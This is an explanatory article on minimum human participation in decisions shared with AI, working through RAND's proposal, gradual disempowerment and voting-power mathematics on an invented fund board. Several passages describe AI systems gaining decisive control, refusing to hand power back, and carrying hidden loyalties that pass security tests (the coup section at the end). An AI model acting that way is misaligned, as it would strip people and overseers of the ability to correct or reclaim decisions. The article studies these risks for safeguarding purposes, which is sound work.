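# Minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions shared with AI, and whether lost human capacity can be restored

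## The proposal and the problem it answers

A human participation threshold is a rule for groups in which people and AI systems decide together. It requires at least a set number of people to be among those whose agreement passes a high-stakes decision. Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, proposed such thresholds for democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They also proposed that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people after handing them to machines. Both proposals address the fear that people may gradually lose their say over collective decisions without anyone choosing to give it up.

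### A board that changes by steps

AI systems with a formal vote already exist, at least on paper. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, an AI system that the fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes as an independent member of the board of directors with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that the vote covers strategic, financial and governance decisions. At the first meeting it attended, SKAI told the board that purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% on the year, to 721 billion tenge. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, from the Prime Minister's office, says SKAI can generate recommendations on every agenda item but does not mention a ballot. Fergana News wondered whether the appointment was a publicity stunt, and it may have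 been. The fund has since begun to build SKAI into an AI platform for its whole group of companies, according to the Prime Minister's office in *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*.

A hypothetical fund has a board of five directors, who pass motions by majority. Any three who agree can decide a matter whatever the other two want, so any group of three or more is a *decisive coalition*. A group of exactly three is a *minimal decisive coalition*, because it stops being decisive if any member leaves. Any three directors can also stop a motion by withholding their agreement, and a group with that power is a *blocking group*.

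The fund buys an AI system to summarise investment proposals. Forty arrive each quarter and the directors have time for only four, so before long the system picks the four. Every director still has a vote, but they never consider the other thirty-six proposals. This is *AI agenda control*, in which AI systems shape which options the human decision-makers see.

The job is lighter now, so when two directors retire, the board leaves their seats empty. Three directors remain, and two can carry a motion. This removal of people from decision-making roles is called *human disenfranchisement*.

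Returns are good, and the three directors give votes to two AI systems. This step, called *AI enfranchisement*, gives the systems decision-making power of their own within the group. The board again has five seats and a majority is again three, so every motion still needs the support of at least one person. Then another director retires and a third AI system takes the seat. Although the majority rule hasn't changed since the start, the three systems can now carry any motion by themselves, and the two remaining people can neither pass a motion on their own nor block one that all three systems support.

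This fund's charter lacks a *human participation threshold*, a clause requiring every decisive coalition to include at least a set number of people, for instance two. With such a clause, three machines voting together could not make a decision, however many seats they held.

Similar changes happen below the board. In the payments office, a clerk at first approves each transfer before the money leaves (a *human in the loop*). Later the system pays by itself while the clerk watches and can stop it (a *human on the loop*). The clerk may come to accept the system's output without checking it enough (*automation bias*), and after some years the fund may have nobody who can value a power station or trace a suspicious payment without the software. This loss of ability, called *deskilling*, affects organisations as well as individuals. If the fund then wanted its decisions back, it would need *reversibility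 capacity*, the ability to return decisions to people within a useful time.

### Gradual disempowerment

If the fund's story were repeated across a whole society, the result would be *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence through many small, individually reasonable handovers to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as an alternative to the more familiar scenario of an abrupt takeover, in which an AI system with bad goals outmanoeuvres its makers. Gradual disempowerment requires neither such a system nor a sudden jump in ability. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

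To the extent that economies, states and cultures serve people, they do so partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these systems' dependence on people. Economies have needed workers, and roughly 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. Even dictatorships had to staff their security forces with people. Institutions that mistreated the people they relied on eventually suffered for it.

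AI that can do the work removes that dependence. Deliberate control then weakens too, because a strike has no force when nobody needs the workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to seek its citizens' support. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can therefore be less responsive to their populations. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since Norway has earned a great deal of money from oil and remained a democracy. The institutions a country has before the money arrives evidently matter as well.

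People also cannot count on one institution to repair another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, the income supports them, but they now depend on a state they used to fund, which gives it economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because measures that protect people's economic position leave them more exposed politically.

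Nobody would call a halt, because each handover has a local justification, usually a good one. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a rival that does not, and a ministry that automates its paperwork will probably serve the public faster. The benefit shows up at once in somebody's budget, but no one tracks the slight fall in human influence over the whole. Prosperity can hide that fall further, since in the milder version of the scenario people grow richer in absolute terms while their share in economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues add that dependence on human participation is hard to value because nobody has yet lived without it.

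Some of the loss comes before the handover. If a firm expects machines to take over a task within a few years, it has little reason to train people for it, and young people have little reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI look more sensible. In the invented fund, the retiring directors would have had few obvious successors.

This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and does not establish that human influence has already fallen, or by how much. Kulveit and colleagues list what researchers would have to track to find out, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats having little influence at a given moment and losing it for good as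 separate quantities.

Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about remedies. Their proposals include legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to work mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues still think such rules could be important intermediate steps. A participation threshold is a rule of this kind, so the objection applies to it in full.

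### What RAND proposed

Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux, a policy researcher, set out to make the erosion measurable in a report RAND published on 20 April 2026. Their model is based on social choice theory, the study of how a group combines its members' conflicting preferences into one decision. Boudreaux explained in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), that they began with human groups, added AI systems, and tracked how small alterations changed the make-up of the decisive coalitions.

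The invented fund followed all three pathways in their model: human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest, since people do not know about options that an AI system has already excluded. An AI system can have a large influence without a vote. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts, 86% of the time, chose the option their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

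Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking the pathways: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. RAND's summary names these without formulas, but the fund example suggests what each would measure. The distribution covers which groups have the power to settle a matter. Size is the number of members in the smallest winning group, which fell from three directors to two when two seats were empty. Composition is the proportion of people and machines in those smallest groups, and it matters most for a threshold. The minimal size is three for both the original board of five people and the final board of two people and three machines, so only the composition shows the change.

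Measures of this kind differ from the usual ones, which track how much control a user keeps over a chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a scale that runs from tasks the AI handles alone, through equal partnership, to tasks it cannot do without continuous human involvement. A director might keep firm control in every conversation with an AI assistant and still sit on a board that three machines can run without human support.

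The report makes four recommendations. Researchers should develop *agency evaluations*, tests of whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or filters the options. Existing evaluations cover a system's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not its effect on who decides. Policymakers should consider participation thresholds. Organisations and governments should monitor the human share of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change will look catastrophic. Organisations should also benchmark their reversibility capacity, which means maintaining the expertise, institutional knowledge and forums for deliberation needed to return to human decision-making.

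The threshold recommendation is that policymakers consider "minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions" for high-stakes domains, based on what each domain needs for legitimacy and reversibility. RAND's summary doesn't give a minimum number or share of people, or a method for deriving one. It also doesn't specify that the minimum must hold in *every* decisive coalition, although a rule that covered only some would leave an all-machine coalition free to act.

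The two criteria also need interpretation. Legitimacy presumably concerns whether those who must live with a decision have reason to accept it as rightful. Reversibility could refer to the decision itself (a missile strike cannot be undone, a budget often can) or to the transfer of power to AI, and the two meanings would not always require the same minimum. The recommendation on reversibility capacity suggests the second meaning. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers raised a related concern in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. They called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where an AI deployment is difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

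Moon and Boudreaux suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could add the composition of coalitions to the dimensions of AI risk that it measures, but they left it to policymakers to set minimum thresholds. Some readers have overstated this proposal. In The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), the commentator Robert Maginnis urged NIST to set enforceable minimum thresholds and presented this as RAND's recommendation.

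In the June interview, Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux also suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether a system's authority covers one task or many. Tracking these would reveal problems that counting coalition members cannot, such as a board of five people who never disagree with their software. There was no sign of a published audit by early December 2026.

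### Needed for the decision, or present in the process

A participation threshold specifies whose agreement a decision needs to pass. It is easily confused with a human in the loop, which is a step in a process where a person must approve an action before it happens.

A decision can have a human in the loop without meeting a minimum number of human votes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the fund's three AI directors vote to sell a power company, and a human company secretary must sign the papers before the sale goes through. If the charter obliges the secretary to sign whatever the board has passed, a human is in the loop, but the decision didn't need any human's agreement. Now suppose the charter requires two human votes for any new trading policy. Two people vote for one, which meets the threshold, and the system then makes ten thousand trades under it with no human in the loop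 to approve them.

Having a human in the loop amounts to a threshold of one when that person is free to refuse. If a payments clerk may turn down any transfer for any reason, no transfer can pass without the clerk's agreement. A human on the loop has a weaker position. A clerk who only watches can still stop a payment, but must notice it and act in time; otherwise the payment goes through.

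## What a minimum number of humans guarantees in a vote

A charter can explicitly require at least two people to agree to a motion. Even if it mentions neither people nor machines, the required majority and the number of AI members together determine the minimum number of people a motion needs, which may be zero. Calculating that minimum uses standard voting theory, which is separate from Moon and Boudreaux's model and mostly decades older.

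### Counting the people a motion needs

Suppose a body of *h* humans and *a* AI systems, each with one vote, passes a motion when at least *q* members (the quota) vote for it. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes such a rule by listing its decisive coalitions, usually called winning coalitions. Napel assumes that a decisive coalition stays decisive when somebody joins it, so the minimal ones are enough to describe the whole rule.

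A decisive coalition has at least *q* members, and at most *a* of them are AI systems, so at least *q* − *a* are human. A coalition of all the AI systems and just enough people to reach the quota has exactly *q* − *a* humans. If the AI systems can fill the quota by themselves, a decisive coalition needs no humans. The fewest humans in any decisive coalition is therefore max(0, *q* − *a*).

With five humans and four AI systems, a majority is five votes, so no motion can pass without at least one human vote. If two more AI systems join, a majority of the eleven members is six, and the six AI systems can pass a motion without any human support. The table shows a body that keeps its five humans and always decides by simple majority.

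| AI members | Votes needed | Fewest humans in a decisive coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

Every two AI seats added to a board lower the minimum number of humans by one. Replacing people with AI systems lowers it twice as fast. On a five-seat board like the invented fund's, each of the first three replacements lowers the minimum by one. A charter is also weaker if it states the quota as a number instead of a fraction. If the nine-member body's rules require "five votes", a fifth AI system is enough to make human votes unnecessary.

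### The minimum as a veto

In a body with *h* humans, requiring at least *k* of them in every decisive coalition is equivalent to letting any *h* − *k* + 1 of them veto a decision as a blocking group.

To prove this, first assume that the minimum holds and that *h* − *k* + 1 people refuse a motion. Only *k* − 1 people remain, one too few for a decisive coalition even if every AI system is in favour, so the motion fails. Now assume that the minimum does not hold. Some decisive coalition then has at most *k* − 1 people, which leaves at least *h* − *k* + 1 people outside it. The coalition can pass its motion even if all of those people refuse, so they are not a blocking group. The result holds for any voting rule, including rules with no quota or with unequal votes.

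The weakness of a low minimum is easier to see by counting how many people it takes to block a motion. Among five people, a minimum of one means that all five must withhold their support to block it. Four AI systems that support a motion need to win over only one person, and the other four people cannot stop it. With a minimum of two, any four people can block a motion. With a minimum of three, any three can, which is an ordinary majority of the humans. A minimum of five gives each person a veto.

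The guarantees so far concern a single motion that passes or fails. When a body considers many options, a group can have the power to block some of them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society might decide which options are acceptable, including which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. One of its principles is that a group should be able to rule out a share of the options proportional to its size, however everyone else votes. The paper cites a 1981 result by the economist Hervé Moulin that no larger guarantee is possible without sometimes ruling out everything. Under a proportional veto, five people in a body of nine could exclude up to about five ninths of the options, and in a body of eleven about five elevenths. Their protection would shrink gradually as AI systems joined, rather than drop suddenly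 to zero as it does under majority voting. But the AI members would also gain a proportional veto.

### The power to act without AI

Humans who can block every motion may still be unable to pass one. They can pass a motion without any AI votes only if there are enough of them to meet the quota (*q* ≤ *h*). If the quota is higher, the AI systems together are a blocking group.

In the UN Security Council, for example, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, according to Napel and leaving abstentions aside. Each permanent member can therefore veto a resolution, but the five together are four votes short of passing one.

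In a mixed body, this matters most for a motion to take away the AI members' votes. If *q* is greater than *h*, that motion needs at least *q* − *h* votes from the AI systems. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gave this dependence on AI systems as one reason a loss of human control might be permanent, because AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back and might not.

A quota can guarantee a minimum number of humans in every decisive coalition and still let the humans act alone, but only when AI members are few. The quota must be at least *a* + *k* for every decisive coalition to include *k* humans, and at most *h* for the humans to be able to act alone, so a suitable quota exists only if *a* + *k* ≤ *h*. The body of five humans and four AI systems can meet both conditions for a minimum of one, with a quota of five. A minimum of three requires a quota of seven, so the five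 humans would need two AI votes even if they were unanimous. With five humans and a minimum of three, a quota alone can meet both conditions only if there are at most two AI members.

### A separate count of human votes

The charter can avoid that limit by counting human votes separately. Suppose a motion needs five votes, at least three of them from people. Every decisive coalition then includes at least three people, and the five people can still pass a motion by themselves. The human minimum can be raised to five without changing the five-vote total.

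If the charter defines the total number of votes required as a majority of all members, adding two AI systems raises it from five to six. The five people keep their veto but can no longer pass a motion without AI votes. Fixing the total at five solves this. A total below half the membership normally allows two opposing groups to pass contradictory motions, and Napel calls a rule *proper* only if it prevents such contradictions. The fixed total is still proper because every motion also needs the votes of at least three of the five people, and two groups with no member in common cannot both include three of them. The total could therefore stay at five even with twenty AI members.

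An alternative to counting human votes separately is to give people heavier votes. Suppose each person has three votes, each of four AI systems has one, and the quota is eleven. Two people and all four AI systems have only ten votes, so every motion needs at least three people. Four people have twelve votes and can pass a motion without AI support. If a fifth AI system is added, two people and the five AI systems have eleven votes, so the minimum falls to two people even though the voting rule hasn't changed. A separate minimum for human votes stays the same when AI systems are added.

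A test that Napel describes shows that no choice of weights reproduces the separate count exactly. With people numbered 1 to 5 and AI systems labelled A to D, people 1, 2 and 3 can pass a motion with A and B, and people 3, 4 and 5 can pass one with C and D. If A and B move to the second coalition and person 4 moves to the first, both coalitions fail, because the first has only four members, which is too few, and the second has only two people. The two coalitions still have the same members between them, so their combined weight is unchanged under any system of weights. But two coalitions that each reach a quota must have a greater combined weight than two that each miss it.

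### When the AI members vote alike

So far the four AI systems have been separate members, but they might instead be copies of one model reading the same papers. Copies may tend to reach the same conclusion. How closely they would agree has to be measured, and the simplest case to calculate is the extreme one, in which they always vote together.

Researchers usually measure a member's influence by how often that member's vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it would change the result. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist interested in voting at the United Nations. Penrose assumed that each of the other voters chooses yes or no at random, as if by tossing a coin. He also calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc that always votes together while everyone else votes at random. People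 who vote alongside copies of one AI model face such a bloc. Researchers largely forgot Penrose's work, and in 1965 an American lawyer, John Banzhaf, reinvented the measure by counting the combinations of votes in which a given legislator could change the outcome. The measure now generally carries both names.

Without any blocs, a member of a nine-person body casts the deciding vote when the other eight split four to four. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the probability of this as 0.273. Suppose instead that the four AI systems vote as a bloc alongside five people, and a motion needs five votes to pass. The five people can vote in 32 equally likely ways. A motion the bloc supports fails only if all five people vote no, and one it opposes passes only if they all vote yes. The bloc therefore decides the outcome whenever the people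 do not all agree, which is in 30 of the 32 cases.

When the AI systems vote as a bloc, a person's vote matters only if the other four people all oppose the bloc. The probability of that is 1/16, whichever way the bloc votes. A person's chance of deciding the outcome is more than four times as high when the AI systems vote independently, even though the charter is the same and a motion still needs one human vote.

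If at least three of the five votes needed to pass must be human, the bloc changes the outcome only when three or four of the five people are in favour, which happens in 15 of the 32 cases. One person's vote decides the outcome if the bloc votes yes and exactly two of the other four people do (probability 6/16), or if the bloc votes no and all four vote yes (1/16). The average of these probabilities is 7/32. Lowering the total quota while keeping the human requirement would weaken the bloc further.

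| Votes needed | AI bloc pivotal | Each person pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 30/32 | 2/32 |
| Five, including three human | 15/32 | 7/32 |
| Four, including three human | 10/32 | 10/32 |
| Three, all human | 0 | 12/32 |

Requiring three human votes halves the AI bloc's overall influence, but has very different effects on its power to initiate action and its power to prevent it. The sociologist James Coleman distinguished these two powers in 1971. Felsenthal and Machover express the power to prevent action as the chance that a member was critical to a motion that passed, and the power to initiate it as the chance that a member was critical to the failure of a motion that did not. Under a plain quota of five, both are 94% for the AI bloc. With three human votes also required, the bloc's power to initiate falls to 32%, while its power to prevent falls only to 88%. The rule therefore limits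 the AI systems' ability to push a decision through much more than their ability to block one. It also lowers the share of motions that pass under random voting from half to about 27%.

The five people could form a voting bloc without changing the charter. If they agree to vote together for whatever most of them prefer, the AI systems lose all influence, and each person is pivotal with a probability of 0.375, the same as in the last row of the table. Gelman uses a five-member bloc in a nine-member body to show why blocs form. Its members gain voting power and outsiders lose it, while the average across the whole body falls from 0.273 to 0.208. But Gelman finds that such blocs tend to be unstable, because outsiders have a reason to lure members away. A person who keeps losing the humans' internal vote could win by joining the AI systems. Unlike a minimum written into the rules, the bloc depends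 on all five people keeping their agreement.

The effect is smaller when the AI systems don't always vote together. If they vote as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise, each person is pivotal about 17% of the time, compared with 6% if the systems always vote as a bloc and 27% if they always vote independently.

### People are not coins

Penrose knew that directors do not vote by tossing coins. In his 1952 book, he defended the assumption by arguing that nobody can easily predict a representative's future decisions, so votes are more random than they seem to the voter. Banzhaf defended it by arguing that a measure of the power "inherent in the rule" should leave aside who happens to hold the seats. Both arguments suit someone writing a charter before the members or the motions are known, but they are less useful for working out how much influence AI has on an existing board.

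Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that people vote at random against US and European election results and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance of casting a decisive vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the electorate. In the data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the size itself, because large elections are close less often than random voting implies. These electorates were much larger than a board, but people's tendency to share opinions and lean one way is at least as serious a problem when five colleagues have read the same briefing.

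The figures for the nine-member body change a great deal when people are more likely to vote one way than the other. Suppose each person independently approves nine motions out of ten, perhaps because an AI system has already removed the doubtful ones. With a quota of five, the AI bloc is pivotal in 41% of votes. Requiring three human votes lowers this only to 40%, whereas under random voting it halved the figure. Nearly all of the bloc's remaining influence comes from blocking motions that most of the people support, which the human minimum does not prevent. If the people always agree, the AI bloc is never pivotal, with or without a minimum. The ratio of 30 to 2 is therefore best read as a warning about how much influence copies could have when people are divided, since it is a poor estimate of their influence in any particular group.

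Voting power and a guaranteed minimum number of humans can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover compare two bodies that both require three votes to pass a motion. One has three voting members and a fourth whose vote has no weight, and the other has four equal voters. Each of the first three members has a 1/4 probability of being pivotal in the first body and a 3/8 probability in the second. If the fourth member is an AI system, giving it an equal vote makes each of the three people more likely to change the result, because one person's vote can now decide a motion without both of the other people supporting it. An organisation that tracked only voting power would record this as a gain for its people, even though it removes each person's veto and lowers the minimum from three humans to two.

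### Decisive groups in Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux took the idea of a decisive coalition from social choice theory, where questions are harder because voters have more than two options. With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which three people rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others.

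In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure avoids this trouble. He required the procedure to turn every combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking, which could contain ties but no cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must rank the preferred option higher. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. No one may be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always follows. Arrow proved that no procedure satisfies all of these conditions when there are more than two options.

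The proof depends on decisive groups. A group is decisive for one option over another if the collective ranking puts the first above the second whenever every member of the group does. A group that is decisive for every pair of options is simply called decisive. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the definition to Arrow and restates the ban on dictators as the condition that no single member is a decisive group.

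A standard version of the argument starts with the group of all voters, which is decisive by unanimity, and repeatedly shrinks it. At each step, the decisive group is split into two parts. The left part ranks three options X, Y, Z, the right part ranks them Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group ranks them Z, X, Y. The whole decisive group prefers Y to Z, so the collective ranking puts Y above Z. If it also puts Y above X, it matches the right part's preference against everyone else's. If it puts X above Y or level with it, then X must be above Z, which matches the left part's preference against everyone else's. Either way, one part has prevailed alone on one pair of options. The economist Amartya Sen later called such a group *almost decisive* for that pair, and the independence condition can be used to show that it is decisive for every pair. Repeating the division eventually leaves a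 decisive group of one.

This argument applies whether the members are humans or AI systems. If a mixed board met all of Arrow's other conditions, it would have a dictator, and that dictator could be an AI system. Real boards avoid this by breaking one of the conditions, usually by allowing circular group preferences and letting the order of votes decide the outcome. The theorem therefore does not predict that a real board will end up with a dictator.

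Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking produces small ruling groups instead. The argument above requires ties to carry over, so if X is level with Y, and Y is above Z, then X must be above Z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept strict preferences consistent but dropped the requirement for ties. He did this in a term paper for a seminar that Arrow, Sen and John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. The only procedures left were what Gibbard called *liberum veto* oligarchies, which include dictatorships, where there is just one oligarch. Under these procedures, the group prefers whatever all the oligarchs strictly prefer, and it never goes against the strict preference of any one of them.

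*Arrovian juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) reaches a similar structure by letting the collective ranking leave some pairs undecided. Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions then imply a unique minimal decisive set, each of whose members has a veto. If the ranking must compare every pair, that set shrinks to one person, as in Arrow's theorem.

If the requirement is weakened again, so that the procedure only has to avoid circles, some voter or group still has a veto. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) sets out a 1977 theorem by Blau and Deb, which assumes that the procedure also treats the options alike and responds to support. If there are at least as many options as voters, some voter has a veto. If there are fewer options, and the voters are divided into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. In the body of five people and four AI systems choosing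 among six options, the AI systems can be counted as one group and each person as a group of one. Then either one person can block a preference of the others, or the four AI systems can do so together.

### RAND's terminal state

Moon and Boudreaux identify "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices" as a formal end point for the erosion of human agency. They propose monitoring for it so that an organisation can judge how far it is from the point of no return.

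The description matches an oligarchy. In a body with finitely many members, removing unneeded members from any decisive coalition eventually leaves a minimal one. If there is only one minimal coalition, every decisive coalition contains it. Each of its members can then block any motion, and nobody outside it can change a result. "All choices" presumably includes changes to the rules, so outsiders cannot regain power by voting. If the coalition consists of AI systems, people have lost formal control and can recover it only if every one of those systems consents.

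But the definition also allows the coalition to consist of people, or of people and AI systems together. Suppose the nine-member body decides that a motion passes when all five people agree, and that AI votes do not count. The five people are then the only minimal decisive coalition, so the body has reached the terminal state, even though its AI members have no formal power and every person has a veto. Requiring unanimity among all nine members also produces a single minimal coalition, made up of both people and AI systems.

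Raising the minimum number of humans can therefore bring a body closer to the terminal state, if closeness is measured by how few minimal decisive coalitions remain. With five people, four AI systems and a quota of five, there are 126 such coalitions, and each contains at least one person. Requiring at least two people leaves 121, three leaves 81, four leaves 21, and five leaves only the coalition of all five people. Someone monitoring this count would conclude that the body was moving steadily towards irreversibility, even though the people's veto was getting stronger.

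Moon and Boudreaux also propose tracking the size and composition of minimal coalitions. Knowing the composition removes the worst of the confusion, because the minimal coalition is entirely human when five people must agree unanimously and entirely machine when the four AI systems rule. Size then distinguishes five people who must all agree from one person who decides for everybody.

The average human share of the minimal coalitions would still be misleading. The body of five people and six AI systems, with a majority of six, has 462 minimal coalitions. They are 45% human on average, compared with 56% in the nine-member body, which looks like a modest decline. But one of the 462 contains no people, so the AI systems can decide a vote on their own. A threshold concerns the fewest people in any decisive coalition, and that number has fallen from one to zero.

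Counting coalitions from the charter also treats copies of a model as separate members. If the six AI systems always vote together, the count of 462 coalitions does not reflect how votes can actually split. The bloc has the six votes needed to win, so the five people cannot affect any result. In practice that body is already in RAND's terminal state, with the bloc as its dictator, though its charter requires only a simple majority.

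## Reasons for a minimum and how high each would set it

Voting theory gives no reason to choose between a charter that requires one human vote and one that requires all of them. Moon and Boudreaux would let the minimum depend on what each domain needs for legitimacy and reversibility. Research on coups suggests that power is safer when many people must cooperate to use it, which would be another reason for a minimum. The three arguments lead to different minimums, and the people who count toward the minimum are not the same in all three.

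### Answering to the people affected

The legitimacy argument has two premises. The first is that whoever makes a decision that binds people whether they like it or not should have to answer to them. The second is that AI systems cannot answer to people in the required way, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives two reasons for thinking so. Voters can remove a US president who takes more risks than they like, and other elected bodies can restrain one in the meantime, but AI agents may face little oversight of that kind. People may also be unable to find out exactly what an AI agent did or why, and without that information they cannot judge whether they would assent to decisions made on their behalf. If both premises hold, AI systems should not be able to make a binding decision without the agreement of accountable people.

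The point about removal is stronger than the point about openness, because ministers also hide their reasons, and a system's logs may be more complete than a minister's memory. An owner can switch an AI system off, but then it is the owner who is accountable.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked them to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most widely shared explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. CIP recruited participants online and two thirds were under 35, so these percentages do not describe the world's population. Majority opinion also doesn't determine what is legitimate, but the answers suggest that better accuracy alone would not make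 people accept such decisions.

But people already accept binding decisions from officials they did not elect. Central bankers set interest rates and food agencies ban additives. If a parliament may delegate those powers to officials, it could arguably delegate them to an AI system on the same terms. Some people would welcome this, since 36.6% of CIP's participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Few wanted to hand over community decisions altogether, whether to a human (the first choice of 8.4%) or to an AI (3.7%).

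The reply is that delegation to agencies leaves somebody accountable in charge. A parliament can rewrite an agency's mandate, question its head and take its powers back. An AI system could hold a similar revocable mandate, for instance to issue building permits, without a human vote on each permit. But if AI votes could decide whether to grant or renew that mandate, nobody accountable would be in charge of the system. The same problem arises when revoking the mandate later cannot undo a decision, such as starting a war. The objection therefore defeats a human minimum that covers every important decision, but not one limited to decisions that are irreversible or that allocate power.

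For those decisions, the natural minimum is a majority of the accountable members, such as three of five directors or 201 members of a parliament of 400. With any lower minimum, a motion could pass even if most of the people who must answer for it opposed it. A human consultant employed by the AI system's supplier would not count, because the consultant does not answer to the public. This is also an argument against an AI veto, since elected members who cannot pass anything without AI votes will struggle to keep their promises.

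### Being able to take decisions back

The reversibility argument has three premises: an institution can take decisions back only while it has people able to make them, people keep that ability by deciding, and without a rule the number who decide will keep falling. It follows that a rule should keep enough people deciding to preserve the ability. Otherwise, a parliament with the legal right to revoke a mandate may have nobody left who can do the work. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux named lost expertise as an obstacle to recovering control, along with the cost and complexity of removing AI systems once many decision-making structures contain them.

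Both obstacles can arise even if the AI system does not resist. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that systems which do exactly what people intend can still reduce people's ability to shape their future, partly because the systems' recommendations change what people want. In their simulations, AI systems could shift human goals drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations use simple learning agents, so they show how such drift could happen but not how fast it would happen in a ministry. Mitelut and colleagues also conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether human agency is being preserved, which would involve AI systems in their own oversight.

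People may not need to keep making real decisions to stay able to make them. Airline pilots practise for engine failures in simulators because they rarely meet one in the air. An institution could likewise train a small reserve of people on old cases and let AI systems make the actual decisions. The reserve might learn faster than people who make real decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people learn well from accurate and prompt feedback and badly when it is noisy or late. Reservists can see the outcome of an old case within minutes, whereas a director who votes to buy a power station may wait ten years.

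This is a good objection on skill, although it depends on how quickly unused skills fade. It is weaker on scale. The invented fund's directors had time for only four of the forty proposals that arrived each quarter, so reviewing all forty without AI would take them about ten times as much time. A few reservists could handle the largest proposals during an emergency, but they could not run the fund for a year. A reserve also needs protection, because AI systems that can pass motions by themselves can vote to abolish it.

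The reversibility argument therefore implies a minimum staffing level. An institution can estimate it by dividing the number of decisions that must continue each month by the number one practised person can make, then adding cover for illness and turnover. On the board, people need enough votes to take decisions back without the AI members' support and to stop those members from closing the reserve of trained staff. Three directors with a secure majority might be enough, even where the office making the decisions needs sixty trained staff.

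### Needing many people to cooperate

One argument for a minimum is that it would keep power dispersed. States have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue, and the risk of refusal has restrained anyone tempted to seize power. AI systems that do the same work could remove that risk. A rule that keeps many people necessary would preserve the restraint.

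Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, which describes three ways advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then deploy, including military robots that pass their security tests. A few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human ability in strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. Hidden loyalties matter for mixed boards because four AI directors from one supplier might all secretly serve the same person. A human minimum would stop them from passing a motion alone, though they might still be able to block one.

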